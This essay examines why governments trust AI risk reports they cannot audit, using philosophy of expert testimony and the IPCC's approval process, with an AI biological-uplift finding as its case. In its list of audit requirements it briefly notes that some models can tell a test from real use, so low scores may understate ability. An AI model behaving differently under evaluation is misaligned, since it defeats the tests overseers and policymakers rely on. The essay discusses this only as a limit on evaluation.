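# How policymakers justify trusting AI risk reports they cannot audit

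## Why governments rely on AI risk summaries they cannot check

Governments that regulate, buy or fund artificial intelligence draw on a few reports about what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that governments agreed to support at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. A newer one is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), which presents the first findings of a panel of 40 experts (the UN Panel). Both are summary assessments, which condense many findings for readers who will not check the sources. Both deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

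Auditing a finding means checking it against the models, data and methods behind it, with enough access to disprove it. Very few officials can do this for findings about AI, but they act on them anyway and often have no better option. Their reliance on a report is warranted if they have good reason, short of an audit, to think it is accurate on the point at issue.

### One finding and what an audit of it would take

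Suppose a health ministry official reads in the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. She has to advise her minister on countermeasures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the report also discusses (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). She wants to know whether the finding is true and how much it should worry her.

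Cases from three companies illustrate the limits of some AI risk tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" under its own rules, without "definitive evidence". Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had reached the company's danger threshold, although its tests so far had not clearly shown this. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to trigger the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk.

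These facts fit two different situations. The models may give a novice real help that the tests have started to detect, or they may give hardly any, and the tests are too imprecise to show that. The studies that Bengio and colleagues cite do not settle which is true. A recent one found that AI without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks, whereas earlier ones, with small samples and older models, found small effects or none. To learn more, the official would have to audit the tests, which would require at least the following.

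- The model. She would need the version that the company tested, and for some tests a version without the filters, since the filters exist to block the very questions at issue. Some techniques that search for hidden behaviour in a model's internal workings require deeper access still.
- The test questions and the marking scheme. Evaluators increasingly keep test sets private, as the UN Panel notes, and for a good reason: a model that met the answers in training can score well without having the skill.
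- The raw results. Evaluators publish biological and chemical results in varying detail and sometimes, because the content is sensitive, not at all.
- Specialist staff. Someone has to know the laboratory work, and someone has to know how models behave under test. Some models can now tell a test from real use, so a low score may not mean low ability.
- Money and legal advice. The most informative experiment is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI model and with, say, the internet alone. Running or publishing one on weapons could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and an auditor has to judge how far the results carry over.
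- Security clearance. Governments classify much of the relevant data, above all data on what state actors do with AI.

A policymaker could not solve this by training a comparable model herself. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the estimate in the 2026 edition, and the leading companies also keep more capable systems in-house than any they sell.

The UN Panel concluded that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Most UN member states depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Governments that do employ experts have limited access to evidence, because those experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

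The Panel's executive summary gives no count behind "most" and does not define sufficient expertise. The body of the report cites a source for a narrower claim, that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it. That claim is enough to explain why governments rely on summaries they cannot check. It is also one of the very few findings in these reports that an official can partly check herself, by asking how many of her colleagues could run a test on a model.

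### Four kinds of document

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report synthesize published research. Panels and writing teams made up largely of academics write such reports for governments in general. Sometimes a single government commissions a report from experts, who write for its own ministers and legislators, as a group did for California in 2025. Developers' staff also write reports on their own models, which regulators, customers and outside researchers read. These include system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Staff at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models themselves and report the results to their own government, to the developers and, when they publish, to the public.

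These documents draw on one another. The companies first reported the biological finding in publications about their own tests. The synthesis then included it, and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) took it from there for the press release announcing the new edition. The finding got shorter along the way. Anthropic's admission that it had found no definitive evidence appears more than sixty pages into the synthesis, in the box on the three companies, but not in the list of key developments at the front or in the press release. An official who reads only the front pages, as busy officials do, sees "could not rule out" without the sentence that explains how little the companies had established.

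The synthesis writers could not fix this by checking the tests. Their job was to bring together existing research, and they point out that developers hold information about training data, safety problems and internal results that outsiders lack. So the official trusts the writers, who largely trust the companies. Government testers are the exception because they at least have access to the model, though only on terms agreed with its developer.

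### The evidence dilemma

The usual reason given for not waiting for an audit is the evidence dilemma, which Bengio and colleagues build their 2026 edition around. Policymakers who act before the evidence is good may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed in the meantime and action may come too late. The dilemma is sharper for AI than for most technologies because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

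Evidence in the series can go out of date before it is published. The January 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, which did far better than its predecessors on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, added a note at the front to remind readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. He called one of the results a breakthrough on a test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

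An audit also takes time, so an official who insists on one has in effect chosen to wait. This explains much of why governments rely on summaries, but it does not show that a summary is right. Someone could fully accept this account of the dilemma and still think the biological finding is overstated or understated. The dilemma also does not favour action over delay, although officials sometimes speak as if it did. When the UN Panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and its members described the dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable".

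The two reports should count as one diagnosis on this point, because the Panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the dilemma and Bengio co-chairs the Panel.

### The reasons officials give

Officials seldom explain in public why they believe a report. They come closest in ministerial forewords, government web pages and launch speeches. These texts are ceremonial and can't be expected to justify that trust fully, but they give the same few reasons each time: many people wrote the report, the writers are independent, many governments nominated experts to it, and everyone needs a common set of facts.

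Ministers often mention how many people took part in the reports. Lee Jong-Ho, then South Korea's science minister, described the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), as "a convergence of knowledge from experts across 30 countries". In a joint foreword to the January 2025 edition, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the UK called it "a global reference point" and credited "over 90 AI experts from different continents, sectors, and areas of expertise". Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, praised the 2026 edition as the product of collaboration across countries, civil society and industry.

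Numbers like these would support a particular finding if several people who knew the subject had examined that finding, had drawn on different evidence, and had been able to change the text. A total for the whole report shows none of this. A hundred contributors who all depend on the same company's test results amount to one witness. The disclaimers are sobering here. The 2026 edition does not necessarily represent the views of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups". Maria Ressa, the UN Panel's other co-chair, told reporters that the Panel had required broad scientific consensus before it included findings, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) records; yet the Panel's disclaimer adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". An official therefore cannot take the list of names as a list of people who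 vouch for the sentence in front of her. (Chappaz and Kyle, to their credit, told readers that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading.)

Independence comes up almost as often. On its web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, last updated June 2026), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that "independent experts" wrote the report and lists the main findings without comment. In a statement released with the UN Panel's report, Guterres called its contents "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government" (United Nations, 2026). Bengio thanked the British government, which commissioned the International AI Safety Report and houses part of its secretariat, for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence".

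For the authors' independence to support a finding, they would have to be free to write things that their sponsors and the AI companies dislike without being penalized. The evidence would also have to be independent. That condition is harder to meet for the biological finding, because the companies built the models, ran the tests and reported the results. UN News (2026) also noted that the companies developing the technology carry out many of the safety assessments. Independent authors can describe such tests honestly and still repeat any errors in them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, went further than Guterres and called the Panel's findings on the unequal benefits of AI "independently verified". The Panel's members claimed only that their report reflected the best available evidence at the time.

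Officials can also justify trusting a report by pointing to the expert their government nominated to advise on it. For the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a short web notice). The Australian department names its nominee as Liming Zhu of the national science agency. This is useful in practice, since an official in Canberra who doubts a passage has someone to call. But nomination is a reason to believe the passage only if governments chose people for their competence in its subject, those people read the draft of that section, and the writers changed the text when an objection was good. Relying on nomination is also in tension with the appeal to independence, because the more say governments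 have over a text through their nominees, the less an official can point to the writers' freedom from governments.

Finally, governments rely on these summaries because they need a common factual basis. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in his foreword to the 2026 edition that it aimed at "a shared, science-based understanding", but he also acknowledged "significant evidence gaps". According to its page on the UN website, the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give delegates to the July 2026 talks in Geneva a "common scientific starting point for discussion". At the launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know."

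Governments have good reason to use a shared report, because it lets negotiators spend the meeting on what to do instead of on whose figures to use. They get that benefit even if the report is partly wrong, so the benefit alone is no reason to believe its findings. There would be reason to believe a finding if governments with opposed interests had each had the chance to challenge it, had employed people who knew enough to do so, and had let it stand. But most of the governments concerned lack such experts, so it is hard to tell what their acceptance of a finding means.

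## Tests for trusting experts whose work one cannot check

Philosophers have asked since Plato how a person without expert knowledge can tell which experts to believe. In the *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. A health ministry official reading about AI and biological weapons has much the same problem. Modern philosophers have argued that people can rationally believe things they cannot check, and have listed signs that an expert deserves belief. They mostly had doctors, court witnesses and climate scientists in mind, and some of the signs are hard to find in a report on AI.

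### Believing on someone else's evidence

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a belief can be rational even if the person who holds it lacks the evidence for it. He himself believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, without having the evidence. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one such belief, but life is too short to gather it for all of them. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim, while a layperson, B, has none and might not understand A's evidence if he saw it. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for example because he knows that A has done the research the question requires. Hardwig thinks that is enough to make B's belief rational. He thinks anyone who denies this has to say that people become less rational as their society learns more.

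B's reasons are about A, though, and don't strengthen the case for the claim. B can also rely on a third person who vouches for A, and the chain can get longer, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence. For the biological finding, that means the companies' own testers.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups analysed it. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. So a minister need not be ashamed of depending on others. But the physicists had an advantage over her, because they met to argue about the analysis before they published and could follow the arguments.

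Hardwig concludes that a layperson who accepts someone as an expert should normally defer. She may raise objections but must let the expert judge them. Hardwig does allow her to refuse if she has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and will discover the bias.

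His advice is less useful when experts disagree. He says a layperson who can't rank them should suspend belief or, if she can't do that, admit that she has no rational basis for picking a side. This gives little help to an official whose minister has to decide about DNA screening this year.

### What a layperson can look at

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses experts who disagree and objects to Hardwig's description of lay trust as blind. He agrees that a layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons, but argues that she can have her own reasons for thinking that one expert has better reasons than another. He lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people who know the field (including their degrees and posts), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

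Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asks what a citizen with a high-school education and a web browser could find out about whether to trust an expert. She groups her criteria under expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", meaning that the expert answers other researchers' evidence and objections.

A layperson can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, because most of the premises require specialist knowledge, but she can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers each objection and the other never does, Goldman takes that as some sign that the first knows more, though he warns that a well-coached witness can also sound quick and sure. Anderson gives a cruder version that is easier to use. For example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils between one species and another, and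 a palaeontologist lists a series of them leading from a four-legged hoofed animal to modern whales. If the denier then just repeats that there are no such fossils, anyone can see that he hasn't answered.

But if he had said that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, Anderson admits, he would have passed. That reply has the form of an answer, and a reader would need some zoology to see that it is false. So the test catches only people who don't bother to reply. A reader can't apply it at all to a report that gives its conclusions but omits the objections its authors considered.

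Anderson ranks people's credentials on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, scientists with doctorates in other fields are a little higher, and active researchers and leaders in the field are at the top, where the weight of their testimony rises steeply. Citizens can rank climate scientists fairly easily using information on the web. Judging credentials for the biological finding is harder because the finding draws on several fields, and a famous computer scientist may rank near the top in one and near the bottom in the others. The official should therefore look for someone on the writing team who knows the subject of the sentence she cares about. Goldman adds that those who award degrees and posts do so partly because a candidate has accepted what they regard as the basic facts of the field, so if the field is wrong about those facts, its credentials will be misleading.

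Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999), whose results Goldman cites, compared published studies of new cancer drugs by who had paid for them. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the funding biased the results, since companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a reader learns little when a company-sponsored study contains no bad news, because such studies rarely contain any, and she learns more when a company reports bad news about its own product.

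The biological finding does fairly well on this test, because the companies said they could not rule out a danger in their own models. Their statement is still weaker evidence than a drug company's admission that its drug failed, because a developer that calls its model dangerous also advertises the model's capability.

A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to spot. Goldman mentions research communities that habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Both people who study catastrophic risks from AI and people who sell AI are open to that suspicion.

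Anderson considers researchers less epistemically responsible if they hide their methods, take their claims to the press before other experts have seen them, or refuse to share data "for no good reason". AI evaluators often have a good reason for secrecy, so she would not call them irresponsible. But the secrecy also prevents most of the experts the official would like to rely on from checking the evaluators' work.

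Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A layperson can use them without expert knowledge because some claims become easy to check later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such claims, especially where there were many possible answers, must know something that others don't.

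The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had published its fourth assessment by 2007, so outsiders have had time to compare its statements with events. They have had less time to do this with the International AI Safety Report, which began only in 2024. Some of that report's findings also cannot be checked this way, because no event could contradict them. For example, the finding that tests "could not rule out" that a model would help novices build a weapon describes only the test results. It would remain true even if nobody ever built a weapon with a model's help, so its truth would not be evidence of foresight.

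### Why a head count can mislead

Goldman shows why the number of experts who agree proves little by itself. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru by himself. He makes the point with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

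Here H is the claim and E is the evidence, an expert's endorsement of that claim. The left side gives the odds on the claim after the endorsement, and the first bracket gives the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the official initially gives a claim a probability of 0.30, and each expert has a 0.8 probability of endorsing it if it is true and a 0.3 probability if it is false. (These numbers are made up.) The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1.14 after one endorsement. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability of 1.14/2.14, or about 0.53.

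If two more experts endorse the claim, and each reached his view independently, she multiplies the odds by 2.67 twice more. The odds rise to about 8.1 and the probability to 0.89.

If the second and third experts only repeat the first, once the first endorses the claim, they will endorse it with probability 1 whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.53.

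A follower can add nothing even if he doesn't always agree with the first expert. If he agrees with 40% of the first expert's true claims and 40% of the false ones, the ratio is 0.4/0.4 and his agreement is no evidence either way. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add something, the second expert has to be more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. He might have run his own experiment, or listened to the first expert's reasons and tried hard to find a flaw in them.

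Most real experts are somewhere in between. The middle column of the table assumes that after hearing that the earlier experts agree, each later expert also agrees with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false.

| Endorsements | Later experts judged independently | Later experts checked a little | Later experts only repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
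| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

By the same reasoning, a small minority can outweigh a large majority. In the example, an expert rejects the claim with probability 0.2 if it is true and 0.7 if it is false, a ratio of about 0.29. If one expert endorses the claim, a hundred others repeat him, and two independent experts reject it, the official should end up at about 0.09, well below where she started.

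The official will never know the real values of 0.8 and 0.3. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, questions the more basic assumption that an expert's judgement is evidence for a claim at all. In the formula, this is the assumption that the ratio is greater than 1, which the example doesn't justify. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it shows the official what to ask about a second endorsement. If the three companies behind the biological finding each used their own tests, their results amount to something like three endorsements. If all three used the same questions or the same outside contractor, one flaw could have spoiled all three results, and she would be closer to the right-hand column.

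### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller 2013) proposes that an outsider should trust a consensus when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation for it. The outsider therefore has to rule out other explanations. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock. They may share a bias or have only misleading evidence. They may also have agreed to present a united position despite their differences, as John Beatty argued American geneticists did in a 1956 report on atomic radiation.

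Miller sets three conditions, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- The members use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, which he calls social calibration. Otherwise they may be agreeing only on words. He cites an account of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo on which delegates could accept phrases such as "reproductive rights" because each side was free to interpret them. The word "meaningfully", in a finding about models that could meaningfully help novices, allows a similar freedom.
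- Several different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way.
- The people who agree are socially diverse.

For diversity, Miller draws on Tucker's *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003). Tucker requires that the group be uncoerced and large, and that no part of it share something else, such as an ideology or an interest, that would explain why its members agree. Soviet biologists who endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theories fail the first condition, because those who refused risked the labour camps.

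Even a free and varied group can go wrong. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whose argument Miller discusses, holds that scientists have often reached a consensus because different biases happened to push different people towards the same theory. The same could happen with AI. A company wants investors to think its models are powerful, a safety researcher needs grants, and a minister wants to be seen to act early, so all three may find it convenient to agree that a risk is serious. This is a good reason to keep Miller's condition about evidence separate from the one about people, since a diverse panel may still depend on only one kind of test.

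Miller also thinks that Goldman makes too much of independence, because people who argue with one another and divide up the work often get better results than people who work alone. The point about arguing is a bit unfair, since Goldman already gives credit to someone who hears a colleague's reasons and tries to refute them, but the point about dividing up the work is a good one. The 99 physicists could not have counted as 99 witnesses, but together they measured something that none of them could have measured alone. An official should value a large writing team for what each member contributed and ignore the number of names.

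Miller's account also helps explain disclaimers in AI reports, such as the UN Panel's notice that its members need not endorse every point. He treats a consensus as a position that members jointly accept, which they can do without each believing it, so the notice is no cause for alarm. But groups accept positions for practical reasons as well as because of evidence, and readers who can't tell which reasons led the group to accept a statement don't know how much to rely on it.

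### How much evidence is enough

Even competent, honest and independent experts have to decide when the evidence is good enough to state something as a finding. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't do this on scientific grounds alone. They accept or reject hypotheses that no amount of evidence can prove completely, so they have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, one would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

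Statisticians make this choice openly when they pick a significance level. At the common 5% level, they accept that when there is no effect, one test in twenty will seem to show one. Rudner quotes a textbook of the time that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

Philosophers, including Heather Douglas and Stephen John, now call the problem inductive risk. More research will not remove it, because there is always more evidence to come. Douglas's *Science, Values, and Citizens* describes science as an ongoing process of gathering and criticising evidence rather than a simple store of facts. Anyone who writes a summary has to stop somewhere in that process and decide what it has established so far.

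The biological finding is a good example. Authors who think it is worse to miss a real danger will write that tests "could not rule out" that the models help novices. Others, who worry more about a false alarm, could describe the same results as no definitive evidence that the models help. Both statements would be true, but an official who reads only one of them adopts its authors' view of which mistake is worse, probably without noticing.

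Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists don't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. This is useful for policy because officials use the same finding for decisions that require different thresholds of probability. A 10% chance that a model gives novices real help may be enough to justify screening DNA orders but not banning the model.

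Rudner had already answered a version of this reply in his 1953 paper. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and that accepting this hypothesis requires a value judgement, as accepting any hypothesis does. But a person can be 10% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion. She argues that scientists who advise policymakers have to communicate their results in some particular form, and that for practical reasons they can't do this without value judgements. This could happen, for example, when authors must use calibrated language, meaning fixed words for fixed ranges of probability. If "likely" means at least 66% and an author's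 estimate is between 60% and 70%, she has to choose between "likely" and a weaker word. Her choice will depend on whether she is more afraid of overstating the risk or of understating it.

Jeffrey's advice is still worth following, within its limits. When an author writes "likely", the reader has a small judgement to make about a borderline case. She has a much larger one to make when the author writes that tests "could not rule out" a danger, because that phrase fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 60%.

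### Five questions to put to a report

An official who can't audit a report can still use these arguments to decide what to ask about it. The answers don't add up to a score. A company's report on its own model does badly on the first question, for instance, but she may still have good reason to believe a damaging admission in it.

1. Who chose the authors, and what are their interests? She should find out who appointed them, who pays them, and whether they or the people who appointed them would lose anything by a different finding. She should also check that somebody on the team is an expert on the particular point she needs.

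2. Who could change the text? Whoever has the last word on a sentence also decides how much evidence is enough for it. If sponsors or companies can edit the draft, she needs to know whether they could soften a finding or only correct its facts. Reviewers who can comment but can't get anything changed give her much less reason for confidence than a long list of their names suggests.

3. Were the checks independent? She wants to know whether anyone other than the people who first reported the finding tested it, using different data or methods, or at least tried seriously to refute it. She should count the sources of evidence and not the documents that cite them.

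4. Can a reader see the disagreement? If the authors print objections and their replies, she can judge whether the replies meet the objections, and she can see roughly how many competent people dissent and on what grounds. When a text shows no disagreement, she can't tell whether the experts agreed or dropped what they could not agree on.

5. Is there a track record, or a way to be proved wrong? For a new body there may be no record yet, and then she should look for statements that could fail: a probability, a date, or a measurement that someone else will repeat. If the authors have made none, she will be no better placed to judge their next report than she was to judge this one.

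## How governments approve the climate panel's summaries

The IPCC has published assessments since 1990, far longer than any AI panel has, and people who design AI reports often cite it as their model. For example, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) advised the UN to involve its member states in an AI report much as the IPCC does. Government delegations go through the IPCC's summaries line by line, with the authors in the room, before the IPCC publishes them. This should reassure an official who worries that nobody in government checked a report, but the delegates check only some things, and they have their own reasons for objecting.

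### From nomination to final draft

Under the IPCC's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013), experts and officials first hold a scoping meeting, and the member governments then decide whether to commission a report and agree its outline. Governments already argue about wording at this stage. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) reports that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in an outline.

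Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected Bureau chooses among them. For the sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, it picked 721 experts from 2,858 nominees, as Crippa and Bayer (2026) report in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*. The Bureau has to aim for expertise and a range of scientific views and regions. Anthropology News points out that a wide spread of nationalities also makes later approval easier, especially when authors know policymakers at home.

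The authors write the chapters from existing research, most of it peer-reviewed. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts review the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who should not be authors or reviewers of the same material. Once the report is final, the IPCC puts the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses on its website. An outsider can then check, as Anderson recommends, whether the experts answered each other's objections.

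Government comments do change the text. Crippa and Bayer collected 4,954 comments on the draft summary of the 2022 report on mitigation (cutting emissions) and analysed 3,646, of which the report's authors incorporated 31%. The United States, for example, asked why solar and wind power had different shares of electricity production when their installed capacity was about the same, and the report's authors rewrote the caption to explain it. Crippa and Bayer tend to count such changes as political influence, which is a bit misleading because this is ordinary good reviewing.

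Crippa and Bayer's more worrying main finding is that IPCC authors were more likely to accept a comment if it came from the country where they worked. They suspect career incentives, because governments hand out appointments and research money. Their evidence is mixed. In a survey of 225 IPCC authors, they randomly varied the nationality of the government behind a comment and found no favouritism. They argue that the survey lacked features of the real process, such as team decisions. Countries with many IPCC authors may also employ people who write better comments, which could explain at least some of the difference in raw acceptance rates.

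### The approval session

Officials read the Summary for Policymakers, which is usually about 30 pages long, but very few read the chapters, which can fill more than 1,000 pages per volume. Governments comment on the summary in writing and then send delegations to a session that lasts about a week. Hughes (2024) describes the session in *The Politics of Approval*. Staff project the text on a screen, and each passage's authors explain the evidence from the podium. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether each one is consistent with the underlying chapter. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If the room can't agree, the chair sends the objectors and authors to negotiate in a smaller group.

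The dispute can be over a single word. In 1995 scientists and delegates from oil-exporting nations debated for two days whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable" or "discernible" before settling on "discernible", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account appears in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*.

Under IPCC rules, the lead authors "should be consulted" about such changes to keep the summary consistent with the report. The rules don't give them a veto, though admirers of the IPCC often say they have one. In practice, the authors have more power than the rules give them. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, writes that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the organisation to severe criticism, but that authors also come under strong pressure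 to compromise.

This power works much better against bad additions than against deletions. Authors can object that a new sentence has no support in the chapter, but if governments agree to delete a supported sentence, the authors can do little except make threats. In 2014 they threatened to resign over a paragraph on climate justice, and the delegates became more cooperative.

A government that still disagrees can have its view recorded, for example in a footnote, but few want to be named there. Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection in 1995 when it would have been the only country named in the footnote. So an official can't conclude from a summary without footnotes that every government was persuaded.

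Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes a study in which Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments. They followed one summary through every revision and found that most changes came before the approval session opened and dealt mainly with clarity, rigour and explanation. Chris Field, one of the researchers, called the approval process "a little jewel", but he is not a neutral judge of it because he had co-chaired one of the working groups.

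### What "likely" means

IPCC authors have to use calibrated language. Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010), in the IPCC's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors*, give these probabilities:

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
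| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. The probability ranges overlap, so every "very likely" statement also counts as "likely".

Terms with fixed probabilities make it easier to see what a delegation wants. The 2007 draft said that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing "very", which would have lowered the minimum probability from 90% to 66%, but the published text kept the word. Nobody could measure a change to "could not rule out" in this way, because that phrase has no fixed probability.

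Many readers don't understand the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC intends. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The participants read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the intended probabilities. Some could consult the IPCC's table of terms, while others saw the numerical range next to the term in each sentence. People's estimates were closer to 50% than intended, which made them too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Printing the range next to the term brought the estimates closer to the official meaning, and this held across languages. Budescu, Broomell and Por had found the same shift towards 50% in an American experiment in 2009.

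The participants were members of the public. Officials who use these reports every week may do better, but an official who copies "very likely" into a memo for her minister should still write "at least 90%" after it.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's best-known mistake was in a chapter of its 2007 volume on climate impacts, which said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if warming continued at its current rate. The chapter cited a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors kept the date. In 2009 the glaciologist Graham Cogley and others traced the claim through its sources, and in January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the claim was poorly substantiated.

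Line-by-line approval could not have caught this error, because the date was not in the Summary for Policymakers. Governments only "accept" the chapters, which means they agree that the report as a whole is balanced. The IPCC must state on the cover that governments have not approved the report in detail. Outsiders found the mistake because the chapter named its source, which they could look up.

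The IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures. The Council published its report in August 2010, as Hicks and Ward note. Several of its recommendations bear directly on the glacier error. It wanted review editors to ensure that authors dealt properly with comments and reflected genuine controversies, and it wanted clearer labels on sources that had not been peer reviewed. It criticised authors in the impacts volume for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence, and said authors should give numerical probabilities only when they had enough evidence. It also recommended an executive committee, shorter terms for leaders and a policy on conflicts of interest.

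The IPCC (2011) later revised its procedures, including those for expert review and approval sessions. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* also connects the glacier error to changes in IPCC procedure. The IPCC now has a protocol for investigating possible errors in its published reports. This should reassure an official, because any body that publishes thousands of pages will make mistakes, and this one has a way to correct them.

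### What agreement leaves out

The IPCC can also mislead readers with accurate statements. Its 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which the IPCC thought was too poorly understood to include. The summary disclosed the omission, but an engineer who used 59 centimetres as the worst case for a sea wall would have made a serious mistake.

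Oppenheimer, O'Neill, Webster and Agrawala (2007) discuss this example in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argue that a panel seeking agreement will tend to emphasise what its members can agree on, often an expected outcome that established models can calculate. It may play down processes that the models leave out, even when these could produce the worst results. They recommend that panels explain more fully where their members disagreed. Rudner would probably have seen a value judgement here too, because leaving out an uncertain process protects scientists from overstating the danger but exposes the people behind the sea wall to harm if scientists understate it.

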